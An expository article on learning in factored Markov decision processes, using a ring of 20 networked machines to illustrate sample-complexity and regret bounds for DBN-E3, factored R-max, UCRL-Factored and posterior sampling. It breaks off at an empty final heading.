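# Provably efficient reinforcement learning in factored Markov decision processes: sample complexity, regret and computation

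## Factored Markov decision processes and how learning in them is measured

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act well in an environment whose rules it does not know by trying actions, observing what follows and collecting rewards. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which lists every state of the environment and gives the probability of each move between states. For an environment with many interacting parts the list is enormous, because every additional on-off component doubles the number of states. A factored MDP describes such an environment part by part. Since the late 1990s researchers have proved that an agent with a factored description can learn near-optimal behaviour in a number of steps that grows with the length of the description rather than the number of states. Most of these results do not show whether a computer can do the necessary calculations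 in reasonable time.

### States, actions and values

A finite MDP has S states and A actions. At each step the agent observes the current state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1. A policy assigns an action to each state.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways of adding up rewards over time to compare policies. In the episodic setting, the environment restarts every H steps, where H is the horizon, and policies are compared by their total reward in an episode. In the discounted setting, the interaction never ends, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. In the average-reward setting, the interaction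 also never ends, but policies are compared by their long-run mean reward per step.

The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation, which in the episodic setting reads

V_h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ P(s'|s, a) V_{h+1}(s') },

where the sum runs over all next states s' and V is zero after the last step. The value of a state at step h is thus the immediate reward plus the expected value of wherever the agent lands, for the best choice of action. An agent that knows these values needs only to pick, in each state, an action that attains the maximum.

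With a known model, one can compute the values backwards from the last step. In the discounted version of the equation, the same function V appears on both sides and a factor γ multiplies the sum. Value iteration solves it by starting from a guess, evaluating the right-hand side at every state, and repeating. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so after k sweeps the error is at most γ^k/(1−γ). Because a sweep goes through every state, it is slow when there are many states.

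### A ring of 20 machines

*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with an administrator who maintains a computer network. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) still uses it as the classic example. The version used from here on has 20 machines in a ring, each either up or down. A machine's next status depends on its current status, its left neighbour's status and whether it is under repair. At each step, the administrator can repair one machine or do nothing, so there are 21 actions. The reward is the fraction of machines that are up.

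Written as an ordinary ("flat") MDP, the ring has 2^20 = 1,048,576 states and about 22 million state-action pairs. Each pair needs a probability for every possible next state, so the full transition table has about 2.3 × 10^13 entries, or some 185 terabytes at eight bytes each. Yet the behaviour of one machine fits in eight numbers, one for each combination of own status, neighbour's status and repair. Guestrin and colleagues use these probabilities of being up at the next step:

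| Own status | Left neighbour | Not under repair | Under repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | 0.95 | 1 |
| up | down | 0.475 | 1 |
| down | up | 0.0475 | 1 |
| down | down | 0.0238 | 1 |

Twenty such tables hold 20 × 8 = 160 probabilities, which determine all 2.3 × 10^13 entries of the flat table. A learner does not know these probabilities and has no reason to assume that they are the same for every machine, so it must estimate all 160.

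Suppose machine 7 is down and the other 19 are up. If the administrator repairs machine 7, it will certainly be up at the next step. Machine 8, whose left neighbour is down, stays up with probability 0.475, and each of the other 18 stays up with probability 0.95. The chance that all 20 will be up is therefore 1 × 0.475 × 0.95^18, or about 0.19. Without the repair, machine 7 comes up with probability 0.0475, and the chance that all 20 will be up falls to about 0.009.

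The same figures illustrate the Bellman equation. If only two rewards remain, the current one is 19/20 whatever the administrator does, so the best action is the one that maximizes the expected number of working machines at the next step. This number is 18.58 after repairing machine 7, 18.15 after a precautionary repair of machine 8, and 17.62 after doing nothing.

### The general definition

Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, give the definition that most later work follows. A state s is a tuple of m variables, or factors, and s[i] denotes the value of the i-th. The action may be a tuple as well. Write x for the state and action together, and let each factor of x take at most K values. The scope Z_i is the small set of factors on which the next value of variable i depends, and x[Z_i] is the part of x that falls in this scope. An MDP is factored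 if its transition probabilities have the form

P(s'|x) = ∏ P_i(s'[i] | x[Z_i]),

with the product running over i = 1, …, m, and if its expected reward is a sum of local terms r_j(x[Z_j]), each with a small scope of its own. The learner observes each local reward separately. If no scope has more than ζ factors, a local table has at most J = K^ζ rows, one for each scope value, that is, for each assignment of values to the variables in the scope.

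The ring fits this form if we treat the action as 20 yes-or-no factors, one per machine, with at most one set to "yes". Then m = 20, K = 2, every transition scope has three factors, and J = 8. The reward is a sum of 20 terms, each worth 1/20 when its machine is up.

The scopes form a graph called a dynamic Bayesian network. It has one layer of nodes for the current variables and another for the variables one step later, with an arrow from each variable in a scope to the variable it influences. Guestrin and colleagues credit Boutilier and colleagues (1995) with first proposing this model for large MDPs. The product formula requires every arrow to run from the first layer to the second, so that the variables' next values are independent of one another given the current state and action.

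This independence holds only within a single step. A failure of machine 1 raises the risk for machine 2 at the next step and for machine 3 at the step after that, and it can affect the whole ring within 19 steps. The optimal value of a state therefore generally depends on all 20 variables jointly, even though each transition table involves only three. Because a compact model does not guarantee a compact value function, some planning methods approximate the value function by a sum of local functions.

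### Regret and sample complexity

Most theory of learning in MDPs uses one of two measures. The first, regret, is the reward an optimal policy would have earned over T steps minus what the learner earned. In the average-reward setting this is Tρ − (r_1 + … + r_T), where ρ is the best achievable long-run average reward. In the episodic setting it is the sum over all episodes of the gap between the optimal value of the starting state and the value of the learner's policy from that state. If regret grows more slowly than T, for instance like √T, the average loss per step goes to zero.

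Sample complexity is the amount of data an agent must collect to succeed, and it is the central question of Kakade's (2003) *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, count the episodes in which the learner's policy falls short of the optimum by more than ε. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC, for "probably approximately correct", if with probability at least 1 − δ this count stays below a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, adopts a variant in which the algorithm must output an ε-optimal policy after a stated number of episodes. For factored MDPs, the aim is to replace S and A in these polynomials with the size of the local tables.

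Regret does not distinguish a few large losses from many small ones, and Dann and colleagues point out that a medical system with optimal regret could still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients. A PAC guarantee does not penalize losses smaller than ε, so an algorithm can satisfy it and still lose ε/2 in every episode forever.

Converting a sample-complexity bound into a regret bound also weakens the guarantee. If at most C/ε² episodes lose more than ε, and the rest lose up to ε each, the total loss over T episodes is at most of order C/ε² + εT. The best choice of ε makes this grow like T^(2/3), worse than the √T that direct regret analyses reach. Dann and colleagues remove the gap by requiring the bound on the number of bad episodes to hold for all ε at once, which implies regret of order √T. Early theorems for factored MDPs bound sample complexity and most later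 ones bound regret, so their exponents are not directly comparable.

Analysis of the average-reward setting also uses the diameter D of the MDP, which Auer, Jaksch and Ortner define in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* as the largest expected travel time from one state to another, over all pairs of states, under the fastest policy for each trip. Exploration may take the learner into a low-reward region from which it needs about D steps to return, and it loses reward until it does. Episodic learners avoid this problem because they restart after at most H steps.

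The diameter can be large for reasons that have little to do with good performance. Under the probabilities in the table above, the chance that up and down machines will alternate around the ring at the next step is at most about 1 in 1,290, whatever the present state and whichever machine the administrator repairs. The ring's diameter is therefore at least about 1,290 steps, although the administrator has no reason to aim for that pattern. Newer bounds often use the bias span instead, which is the largest difference in cumulative reward between two starting states and never exceeds D.

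### The lower bound for flat learners

Osband and Van Roy state a lower bound of Ω(√(SAT)) on the regret of a learner that knows only that its MDP has S states and A actions. This means that for every algorithm there is an MDP of that size on which the algorithm's regret is at least a constant times √(SAT).

The reasoning starts from a problem with one state, which Osband and Van Roy (2016) work through in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*. Every action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0, except for one action that gives 1 with probability 1/2 + √(A/T). In T steps, the learner tries at least one action no more than T/A times. With n trials, it can estimate a probability only to within about 1/√n. For n = T/A, this error is √(A/T), which equals the better action's advantage. The learner therefore cannot find the better action reliably, and it loses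 about √(A/T) in reward per step, or √(AT) in total.

Auer and colleagues extend this to many states. They start with a pair of states, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1, and a probability of order 1/D of moving from one to the other. They join S/2 copies of this pair, and in just one copy, one action makes the move from the reward-0 state to the reward-1 state slightly more likely. What the learner finds out in one copy doesn't help it in another, so it has to test a number of state-action pairs proportional to SA, each many times. The regret is therefore at least of order √(DSAT) when S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log_A S and T is at least DSA.

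Dividing the simpler bound by T gives an average loss per step of about √(SA/T). This falls below the largest possible reward only when T exceeds SA, which for an MDP the size of the ring is 22 million steps, or 255 days at one step per second. Reducing the average loss to 0.1 takes SA/0.01, or 2.2 billion steps, which is about 70 years at the same rate. Both figures leave out constant factors, which are well below 1 in the known proofs, but each extra machine roughly doubles the time whatever the constants are.

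Better flat algorithms do not help, because they can only approach the bound. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first computationally tractable method whose regret matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, with the bias span in place of D. The regret matches only after a long initial period. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) shortened that period from a length proportional to S^40 A^20 to one proportional to S³A. For the ring, S³A is still 2.4 × 10^19.

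The number of samples needed grows with the number of states even when the learner doesn't have to travel between them. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) considers a learner that can request samples from any state-action pair, and proves that in the average-reward setting it needs a number of samples proportional to SA times the bias span, divided by ε², up to a logarithmic factor. In the episodic setting, Steier gives SAH³/ε² episodes as the best possible rate when the transition probabilities may change from step to step within an episode.

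These theorems concern the worst MDP of a given size, which is built so that observations in one state give no information about any other. They therefore don't prove that the ring is hard. In the ring, observing machine 7 while its neighbour is down gives information about every state in which those two machines have the same statuses, whatever the other 18 are doing. A learner that knows the scopes only has to handle MDPs with those scopes, so the flat bound does not apply to it.

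### Few samples, much computation

Factoring reduces the amount of data needed. For each table entry, 400 observations are enough to estimate it with a standard error of at most 0.025, which makes 64,000 observations for all 160 entries. Each step of the ring provides 20 observations, one per machine, though some combinations occur much more rarely than others.

Even with good estimates, the learner still has to plan, which means working out what to do in the estimated model. One plain sweep of value iteration over the ring takes about 2.3 × 10^13 multiplications, which a computer performing 10^15 per second finishes in a fraction of a second. For 40 machines, the local tables only grow from 160 numbers to 320, but the sweep grows to about 5 × 10^25 multiplications and takes about 1,600 years. Cleverer summation greatly shortens the sweep, but the list of values still has one entry per state,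 or about 10^12 entries for 40 machines and 10^30 for 100.

Theorists usually separate the difficulty of learning from that of planning by assuming a planner, a procedure that takes a fully specified factored MDP and returns a policy within a chosen tolerance of the optimum. Osband and Van Roy describe their results as a reduction of learning to planning, and they acknowledge that planning may take exponential time in the worst case. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each call to the planner counts as a single step. Access to a planner does not make every algorithm oracle-efficient. Many learners keep a set of models that fit the data and plan for the most rewarding one, and a planner that handles one given model does not by itself search such a set. Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*,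 report that all but one of the earlier regret-minimising algorithms for factored MDPs take time exponential in the number of state variables even with a planner.

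## DBN-E3 and factored R-max: the first polynomial sample bounds

Kearns and Koller (1999) gave the first polynomial bound for learning in factored MDPs in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*. They extended E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), which Kearns and Singh had published a year earlier for flat MDPs, and called the new version DBN-E3, after the dynamic Bayesian network that records the scopes. The learner knows the scopes and the rewards and estimates only the transition tables. It acts in one long run without restarts and plans H steps ahead. With discounting, H is 1/(1−γ). In the average-reward setting, H is the mixing time of the optimal policy, roughly the number of steps after which its average reward no longer depends on where it started.

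### From known states to known scope values

E3 counts how often it has tried each action in each state. In a state it has not yet learned, it takes the action it has tried least. Once it has tried every action in a state n times, for a suitable n, the estimated probabilities are accurate and E3 treats the state as known. By the pigeonhole principle, some state becomes known within about SAn steps. This guarantee is of little use for the ring of 20 machines, where SA is 22 million.

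DBN-E3 instead counts how often each scope value occurs. Suppose machine 8 is up, machine 7 is down and the administrator is not repairing machine 8. The next step adds one observation to that row of machine 8's table and one to a row of every other machine's table. A row is known once it has n observations. A state-action pair is known once all 20 rows it uses are known, even if the ring has never been in that state. After learning the four no-repair rows of every machine, 80 in all, the learner can predict the effect of doing nothing in every state.

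In general, Kearns and Koller count one row for each combination of an action, a variable and an assignment of values to the variables in its scope, which gives 21 × 20 × 4 = 1,680 rows for the ring. They note that the number may be much lower when a variable behaves identically under several actions. Each machine in the ring behaves the same under all 20 actions that do not repair it, so the ring needs only 160 rows.

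The pigeonhole principle now applies to each table separately, so after 8n steps every machine's table has at least one row with n observations. *Sample Efficient Feature Selection for Factored MDPs* (Guo and Brunskill, 2017) uses the same counting argument and describes the rows as buckets, one of which receives a new sample at every step. The remaining rows can take longer to reach n observations, because some combinations of values may be rare unless the learner deliberately brings them about.

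### How errors in the tables affect a policy's value

Estimated tables are useful only if small errors in them lead to small errors in the predicted rewards. Kearns and Koller's simulation lemma shows that they do. Let ℓ be the number of table entries, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. If every estimated entry is within α of the true one, with α of order (ε/(H²ℓ))², then any policy's average reward over H steps, from any starting state, differs by at most ε between the estimated and true models.

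The proof is difficult because the probability of a path through the state space is a product of mH table entries, and the same absolute error matters more when an entry is small. An error of 0.01 changes an entry of 0.95 by about 1% but an entry of 0.0238 by 42%. Kearns and Koller therefore choose a cutoff β. The chance that a path of H steps uses any entry below β is at most Hℓβ, so ignoring those paths adds little error. On every other path, each entry has a relative error of at most α/β, and the probability of the whole path is off by a factor of at most (1 + α/β)^(mH). With β = √α, both kinds of error shrink in proportion to √α, so the lemma requires α to scale with the square of the desired accuracy.

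The squaring greatly increases the number of observations needed. Estimating a probability to within α takes about 1/α² observations, so the lemma requires about H⁸ℓ⁴/ε⁴ per row. For the ring, with H = 10, ε = 0.1 and ℓ = 160, that is 6.6 × 10²⁰, ignoring constants.

A shorter argument gives a much better bound by replacing the true tables with the estimated ones one at a time. If the variables are binary, each replacement shifts at most α of probability per step, so m replacements over H steps shift at most mHα. Setting α = ε/(mH) is therefore enough, which takes about (mH/ε)² observations per row, or 4 million for the ring. Osband and Van Roy note that the early polynomial bounds contain several high-order terms. Their own analysis bounds regret instead, at order √T.

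### Exploiting, or planning towards the unknown

In a state where all the relevant rows are known, the learner can learn nothing it needs from its next action, so it must either collect reward or travel to a state where some row is still unknown. Flat E3 handles this choice with a model in which every unknown move leads to a single absorbing state. In a factored model, this construction would make the scopes large, because whether a state is unknown depends on all the variables together.

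Kearns and Koller instead give each variable one extra value, w, for "wandering". A variable whose current row is unknown takes the value w and keeps it. Any variable with a w in its scope also becomes w at the next step, so in the ring w spreads from each machine to its right-hand neighbour. Each variable still depends only on its original scope, so a planner that relies on small scopes can handle the enlarged model.

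The learner then calls the planner twice, with different rewards. For exploitation, each reward term that involves a w is −1, which makes the total reward zero or less. For exploration, each such term is 1 and all others are 0.

At least one of the two plans is useful. If the optimal policy for the real environment almost always keeps to known rows for the next H steps, it earns nearly as much in the exploitation model, and the planner can find a policy about as good. Otherwise it reaches an unknown row with appreciable probability, so some policy in the exploration model does too. With k reward terms and an acceptable loss of ε, Kearns and Koller put this probability above ε/((k+1)H), which is about 1 in 2,100 for the ring, where k = 20. The learner chooses between the plans by comparing the exploitation plan's predicted return with the optimal return. DBN-E3 takes the latter as an input,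 though a search over possible values can replace it.

The bound on learning time comes from counting exploration runs. Each run of H steps has probability at least p of adding an observation to an unknown row. There are at most ℓ rows, and each needs n observations, so the learner makes at most ℓn/p exploration runs on average before it has nothing left to explore. The number of states does not appear in this bound. An approximate planner lowers the guaranteed p by a further factor of about kH, but p remains polynomial. The reduction occurs because the planner maximizes the total exploration reward rather than the chance of reaching an unknown row.

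Exploration in the ring is much easier than this worst case because no table depends on the status of more than two machines. The learner therefore never has to produce the alternating pattern that makes the ring's diameter so large. Suppose the learner needs data on machine 8 when machines 7 and 8 are both up and it does not repair machine 8. It can repair machine 7 and then machine 8. Machine 7 stays up during the second repair with probability at least 0.475, and any third action except repairing machine 8 then yields the observation. Each observation therefore takes at most 3/0.475, or about 6.3, steps on average. Collecting 400 of them for every machine takes at most about 50,000 steps, in which the ring can pass through no more than 5% of its states. The hardest pair to arrange is two neighbours that are both down, but even when both are up, doing nothing brings them both down at the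 next step with probability at least 0.05², or 1 in 400, and waiting longer improves the odds.

Kearns and Koller's main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, DBN-E3 comes within ε of the optimal average reward after a number of steps polynomial in ℓ, H, 1/ε and 1/δ. DBN-E3 is also oracle-efficient. In the discounted setting, the algorithm eventually halts and outputs a policy that is near-optimal from its current state.

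A learner that learns values directly, rather than learning the tables, can fail to achieve such a result. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) constructs a family of factored MDPs with H variables of four values each, deterministic transitions and only one variable in each scope. A learner that fits a model needs a number of episodes polynomial in H. The paper compares it with learners that observe a state only through the values assigned to it by a set of candidate functions, which are the optimal value functions of the models in the family. With far fewer than 2^H episodes, any such learner has at least a one-in-three chance, on some member of the family, of ending with a policy more than 1/2 below the optimum, where total reward is at most 1. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a richer set of candidate functions can reveal the state and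 escape this bound.

### Factored R-max and factored interval estimation

DBN-E3 needs two plans and a rule for choosing between them. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) had removed that choice for flat MDPs. Its learner always has a complete model, which at first assumes that every unexplored action is as rewarding as possible, and always follows the optimal policy for that model. This assumption leads the learner to try unexplored actions, so it needs no separate exploration mechanism.

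Factored R-max applies the same optimism to scope values. In its model, any state-action pair that uses an unknown row leads to the maximum reward forever. Guestrin, Patrascu and Schuurmans proposed the algorithm in 2002. Strehl proved in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Factored-State MDPs* (2007) that it acts near-optimally except on a number of steps polynomial in the size of the factored description. Strehl describes the result as equivalent to Kearns and Koller's but in a more general setting.

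The proof resembles the explore-or-exploit argument. The optimal value in the optimistic model is at least as high as in the real environment. If the learner's policy keeps to known rows, it earns roughly what the model predicts, so it is near-optimal. A policy that falls more than ε short of optimal must therefore have an appreciable chance of reaching an unknown row.

One can work out the powers in such a bound for discounted rewards and yes-or-no variables. Values now go up to H = 1/(1−γ), so table errors of size α change a value by at most about mH²α, and each row needs about m²H⁴/ε² observations. There are at most mJ rows. A policy that falls short by ε must reach an unknown row within about H steps with probability of order ε/H, so each useful observation may take up to H²/ε steps. Multiplying these three quantities gives

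number of clearly suboptimal steps ≲ m³ J H⁶ / ε³,

up to constants and logarithms. The accuracy thus enters with the third power, the horizon with the sixth and the number of rows per table with the first. The same calculation for a flat table gives S²AH⁶/ε³.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value), the factored expression comes to 6.4 × 10¹⁰ steps for the ring and the flat one to 2.3 × 10¹⁹. Both figures are calculated as if every unknown row were as hard to reach as the proof allows, so they are not estimates of actual learning time. The difference in growth matters more. Going from 20 machines to 40 multiplies the factored bound by 8 and the flat one by about 2 × 10¹².

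One weakness of R-max is that it ignores a row's data until the count reaches the threshold. If 100 repairs of machine 8 have all succeeded, a standard 95% confidence interval already excludes success rates below 0.86, yet a learner with a threshold of 400 still treats a repair's outcome as unknown. Interval estimation reduces the optimism gradually, as the confidence interval around each estimate narrows. Strehl and Littman (2008) analyse a flat version, correcting some errors in their earlier account. Strehl's factored interval estimation applies the idea to the local tables and has a polynomial guarantee like that of factored R-max. Strehl expects it to outperform factored R-max in most domains, but worst-case bounds of this kind do not show this advantage.

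### What the guarantees assume

All three algorithms must be given the scopes in advance. Kearns and Koller think this is often reasonable, because people tend to understand which parts of a system affect which others even when they do not know the probabilities. *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* (Strehl, Diuk and Littman, 2007) combines factored R-max with a method that learns the scopes.

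The bounds also depend on the largest scope, even if the variable with that scope doesn't affect the reward. In Guo and Brunskill's example of making tea beside a window, modeling the sky may require weather data and the date, while making the tea may require only the water temperature. An R-max learner has an incentive to investigate the sky because its model assigns high reward wherever a row is unknown. DBN-E3 can leave such rows unlearned if it already has a near-optimal plan.

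In the average-reward setting, the mixing time can grow exponentially with the number of variables even when the model is factored. Kearns and Koller give the example of the Ising model of interacting magnetic particles, in which each variable depends on at most four others. They prove an upper bound on the mixing time that is exponential only in the size of the largest group of variables that all influence one another, directly or through others. In two networks from applications, with ten and eight variables, the largest group had three or four. In the ring, all 20 machines belong to one group. If the administrator does nothing, the bound is of order 10²², though the ring may mix far faster.

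The most demanding assumption is access to a good planner. Kearns and Koller allow the planner to lose a fraction ρ of the optimal return, but their derivation then guarantees the learner only about 1 − ρ times the optimum, so getting within ε of the optimum also requires a small ρ. Szita and Lőrincz (2009), in *Optimistic Initialization and Greediness Lead to Polynomial Time Learning in Factored MDPs*, observe that the factored versions of E3, R-max and interval estimation all rely on near-optimal planning, for which they knew no polynomial-time algorithm. Their own method runs in polynomial time because it computes only an approximate solution.

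## UCRL-Factored and posterior sampling: regret that grows with the local tables

In 2014, Osband and Van Roy proved √T regret bounds for two algorithms for factored MDPs. The bounds depend on the size of the local tables rather than the number of states. UCRL-Factored keeps a confidence set for each local table and follows the best policy for the most rewarding model in these sets. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) draws one plausible model at random and follows the best policy for that model. Both work in episodes of H steps, and both need to be given the scopes and a planner.

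### How each algorithm chooses a policy

UCRL-Factored adapts UCRL2, the flat algorithm that Auer and colleagues analysed. It measures errors by the L1 distance between two distributions, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. At the start of episode k it proceeds as follows:

1. For each row of each transition table, it takes the observed frequencies of the variable's next values and the number n of observations behind them.
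2. Around these frequencies it forms a confidence set, which contains every distribution within L1 distance √(d/n), where d = 4K log(4mJk/δ). It forms a similar interval for each local mean reward.
3. It calls a planner that searches all models whose rows lie in these sets, and obtains a policy whose value in the most rewarding model is within √(H/k) of the maximum.
4. It follows this policy for H steps and records every local reward and every variable's next value.

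In the ring of 20 machines, suppose that after 1,000 episodes the learner has 400 observations in which machine 8 is up and not under repair while machine 7 is down. Machine 8 stayed up in 190 of them, a frequency of 0.475. With δ = 0.05, d is about 131 and the radius is 0.57. For a variable with two values, the L1 distance is twice the difference in probability, so the confidence set for the probability of staying up runs from 0.19 to 0.76. An optimistic planner will normally use 0.76, because working machines earn reward.

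PSRL starts from a prior, a probability distribution over models that expresses what the learner considers plausible before it has data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observations to give a posterior. At the start of each episode, the learner draws one model from the posterior, uses an ordinary planner to find a policy within √(H/k) of optimal for that model, and follows the policy for H steps. If the prior treats the ring's 160 probabilities as independent, so does the posterior, and drawing a model means drawing 160 numbers. With a uniform prior and the same 400 observations, the number drawn for machine 8 has a mean of 0.475 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so it usually falls between 0.43 and 0.52.

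PSRL needs no separate exploration rule. The posterior for a row with few observations is wide, so in some episodes the sampled model makes that row look rewarding, and the learner tries it.

### Removing the unknown optimal policy

Let M* be the true environment and π* its optimal policy. In episode k, the algorithm chooses or draws a model M_k and follows a policy π_k. Let V(M, π) be the value of policy π in model M from the episode's starting state. The regret of episode k is V(M*, π*) − V(M*, π_k).

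This expression is hard to bound directly because the learner never observes what π* would have done. The proof therefore adds and subtracts V(M_k, π_k), the value that the learner expects from its policy:

regret = [V(M*, π*) − V(M_k, π_k)] + [V(M_k, π_k) − V(M*, π_k)].

The left-hand bracket adds no regret for either algorithm, apart from the planner's tolerance. UCRL-Factored maximizes over a set of models. If M* is in the set, the maximum is at least V(M*, π*), so the bracket is at most zero.

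PSRL has no such guarantee in a single episode, since the drawn model may have a lower optimal value than the true one. Its proof uses an observation from *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013). If the true environment is drawn from the prior, then M* and M_k have the same distribution given everything the learner has seen. Their optimal values therefore have the same expectation, and the bracket averages to zero. For either algorithm, the planner's tolerances add up to at most 2√T over T steps.

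The remaining term, V(M_k, π_k) − V(M*, π_k), is the amount by which the learner overestimates the value of its own policy. It involves only the policy the learner follows, so the learner's observations provide direct evidence about its size.

### From an episode's value to one-step errors

The Bellman equation breaks the overestimate into single steps. Write x_h for the state and action at step h, r_k and P_k for the rewards and transitions of M_k, r* and P* for the true ones, and V_h for the value of π_k in M_k from step h onwards. At the first step, both the immediate reward and the next-state distribution may be wrong, which contributes

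r_k(x_1) − r*(x_1) + Σ (P_k(s'|x_1) − P*(s'|x_1)) V_2(s'),

with the sum running over all next states s'. This is the one-step Bellman error. After accounting for it, the overestimate that is left is the one from step 2 onwards, averaged over the states to which the real environment leads. The same calculation applies there, and repeating it to the end of the episode gives

V(M_k, π_k) − V(M*, π_k) = expected sum of the Bellman errors at x_1, …, x_H,

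where the expectation is over episodes in the real environment.

The states in an actual episode differ from this average by chance. The deviations have mean zero at every step, so over T steps they mostly cancel. For UCRL-Factored, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds their sum by a multiple of D√T with high probability. The proof for PSRL bounds expected regret, so it does not need this step.

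To bound a single Bellman error, let Ψ be the span of the value function, the difference between its largest and smallest values. The differences P_k − P* sum to zero, so subtracting a constant from V changes nothing. Subtracting the midpoint of its range leaves values of size at most Ψ/2, and therefore

Bellman error ≤ |r_k(x) − r*(x)| + ½ Ψ ‖P_k(·|x) − P*(·|x)‖,

where ‖·‖ stands for the L1 distance. The reward error splits into local terms at once, because the reward is a sum.

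### The error of a product is at most the sum of the factors' errors

The transition error still involves a distribution over all 2^20 next states. Estimating this distribution as a whole would be impractical, because the standard inequality requires about 1.45 million observations of a single state-action pair to give an L1 radius of 1. Osband and Van Roy avoid doing so with a lemma about product distributions.

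Take two variables. Let p and q be the true distributions of their next values, and p̃ and q̃ the estimated ones. For any pair of values i and j,

p_i q_j − p̃_i q̃_j = q_j (p_i − p̃_i) + p̃_i (q_j − q̃_j).

Take absolute values and sum over all i and j. In the term with q_j, summing over j leaves Σ|p_i − p̃_i|, because the q_j add up to 1. In the other term, summing over i leaves Σ|q_j − q̃_j|, because the p̃_i add up to 1. Hence

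‖pq − p̃q̃‖ ≤ ‖p − p̃‖ + ‖q − q̃‖.

For example, if one machine stays up with probability 0.95, estimated as 0.90, and another with probability 0.475, estimated as 0.525, each factor's L1 error is 0.1. The joint distribution over the four outcomes has an L1 error of 0.1425, less than the factor errors' sum of 0.2.

With more variables, one can treat all but the last as a single factor and repeat the argument. This gives

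‖P_k(·|x) − P*(·|x)‖ ≤ Σ ‖P_{k,i}(·|x[Z_i]) − P*_i(·|x[Z_i])‖,

summed over the m variables. The idea of replacing the tables one at a time also gave the shorter simulation argument for DBN-E3. Here it allows the learner to keep a separate confidence set for each local row. Both M_k and M* lie in these sets with high probability, so variable i contributes at most twice the radius of its current row.

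### How wide the confidence sets must be

The radius comes from an inequality of Weissman and colleagues. For a variable with K values and n observations of a row, the probability of an L1 error of ε or more is at most exp(K log 2 − nε²/2). To bring this below δ', Osband and Van Roy set ε = √(2K log(2/δ')/n). They choose δ' = δ/(2mJk²) so that the failure probabilities of all rows in all episodes add up to less than δ.

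Deng, Devic and Juba (2022) report a technical error in this step in Appendix C.2 of *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions*. Substituting the chosen ε into the inequality gives a failure probability of (δ')^K, which they say exceeds δ' when K is greater than 1. It is actually smaller, because δ' is below 1. With K = 2 and δ' = 0.01, for example, the failure probability is at most 0.0001, a hundredth of what the proof allows.

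The original step is therefore valid and gives no reason to correct the regret bound, but its radius is wider than necessary. Deng and colleagues derive a replacement, √((2K log 2 + 2 log(1/δ'))/n), that also satisfies the inequality and is about 25% narrower in this example.

### Counting the visits

Each row's radius shrinks like 1/√n, and each step of the environment uses one row from every table. If a row receives N observations in total, its radii sum to at most

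√d (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N) ≤ 2√(dN).

A table has at most J rows, and their visit counts N add up to T. The sum of 2√(dN) over the rows is largest when the visits are spread evenly, so it is at most 2√(dJT). For example, over 10,000 steps on a table with eight rows, the terms 1/√n add up to at most about 566.

The learner updates its counts only between episodes, so late in an episode it uses an outdated n. Osband and colleagues handle this for flat MDPs, and the same reasoning works row by row. A row gets fewer than 2H visits in total during episodes that start with its count at or below H. Once the count exceeds H, a single episode can at most double it, so the outdated count inflates the radius by a factor of at most √2.

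Each of the m tables contributes at most twice its radius to the L1 error, and the radii of one table sum to about 2√(dJT). To bound the Bellman error, we multiply the L1 error by half the span, which is at most H/2. The leading term of the regret bound is therefore about 2mH√(dJT). Since d is 4K times a logarithm, the bound is about 4mH√(JKT log(4mJT/δ)), apart from smaller terms.

### The regret bounds

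For tables of different sizes, let table j have J_j rows and let its variable take K_j values. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL-Factored is at most of order

D Σ √(J_j K_j T),

up to logarithms, where the sum runs over the m tables and the reward per step is at most 1. For PSRL, the expected span of the optimal value function replaces D. The span can be exponentially smaller than D. In an episodic problem, H can replace either quantity. This matters for the ring, whose diameter is at least about 1,290 even when an episode lasts only 10 steps.

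The bound has a separate term for each table, so one large table increases only its own term. If one machine in the ring depended on one more neighbour, its table would grow from 8 rows to 16, its term by a factor of √2, and the whole sum by about 2%. The bounds for DBN-E3 and factored R-max depend on the largest scope instead.

Osband and Van Roy also state a simpler form for problems in which all scopes have the same size, every variable takes K values and there are m − 1 reward terms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL-Factored is at most

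15mH√(JKT log(12mJT/δ)).

The constant 15 covers the leading term, the reward errors, the chance deviations and several rounding steps. PSRL's expected regret satisfies the same bound with the logarithm replaced by log(2mJT).

"Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs" bases its claim of near-optimality on a simple case. For m separate components, each with S states and A actions, the upper bound on regret is of order mS√(AT) and the lower bound is of order m√(SAT), ignoring the horizon H. The bounds differ by a factor of √S, where S counts only one component's states, so the gap is small even when the joint state space is enormous. F-UCBVI and F-EULER later reduced the dependence on H and on the table sizes.

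### What the bound guarantees for the ring

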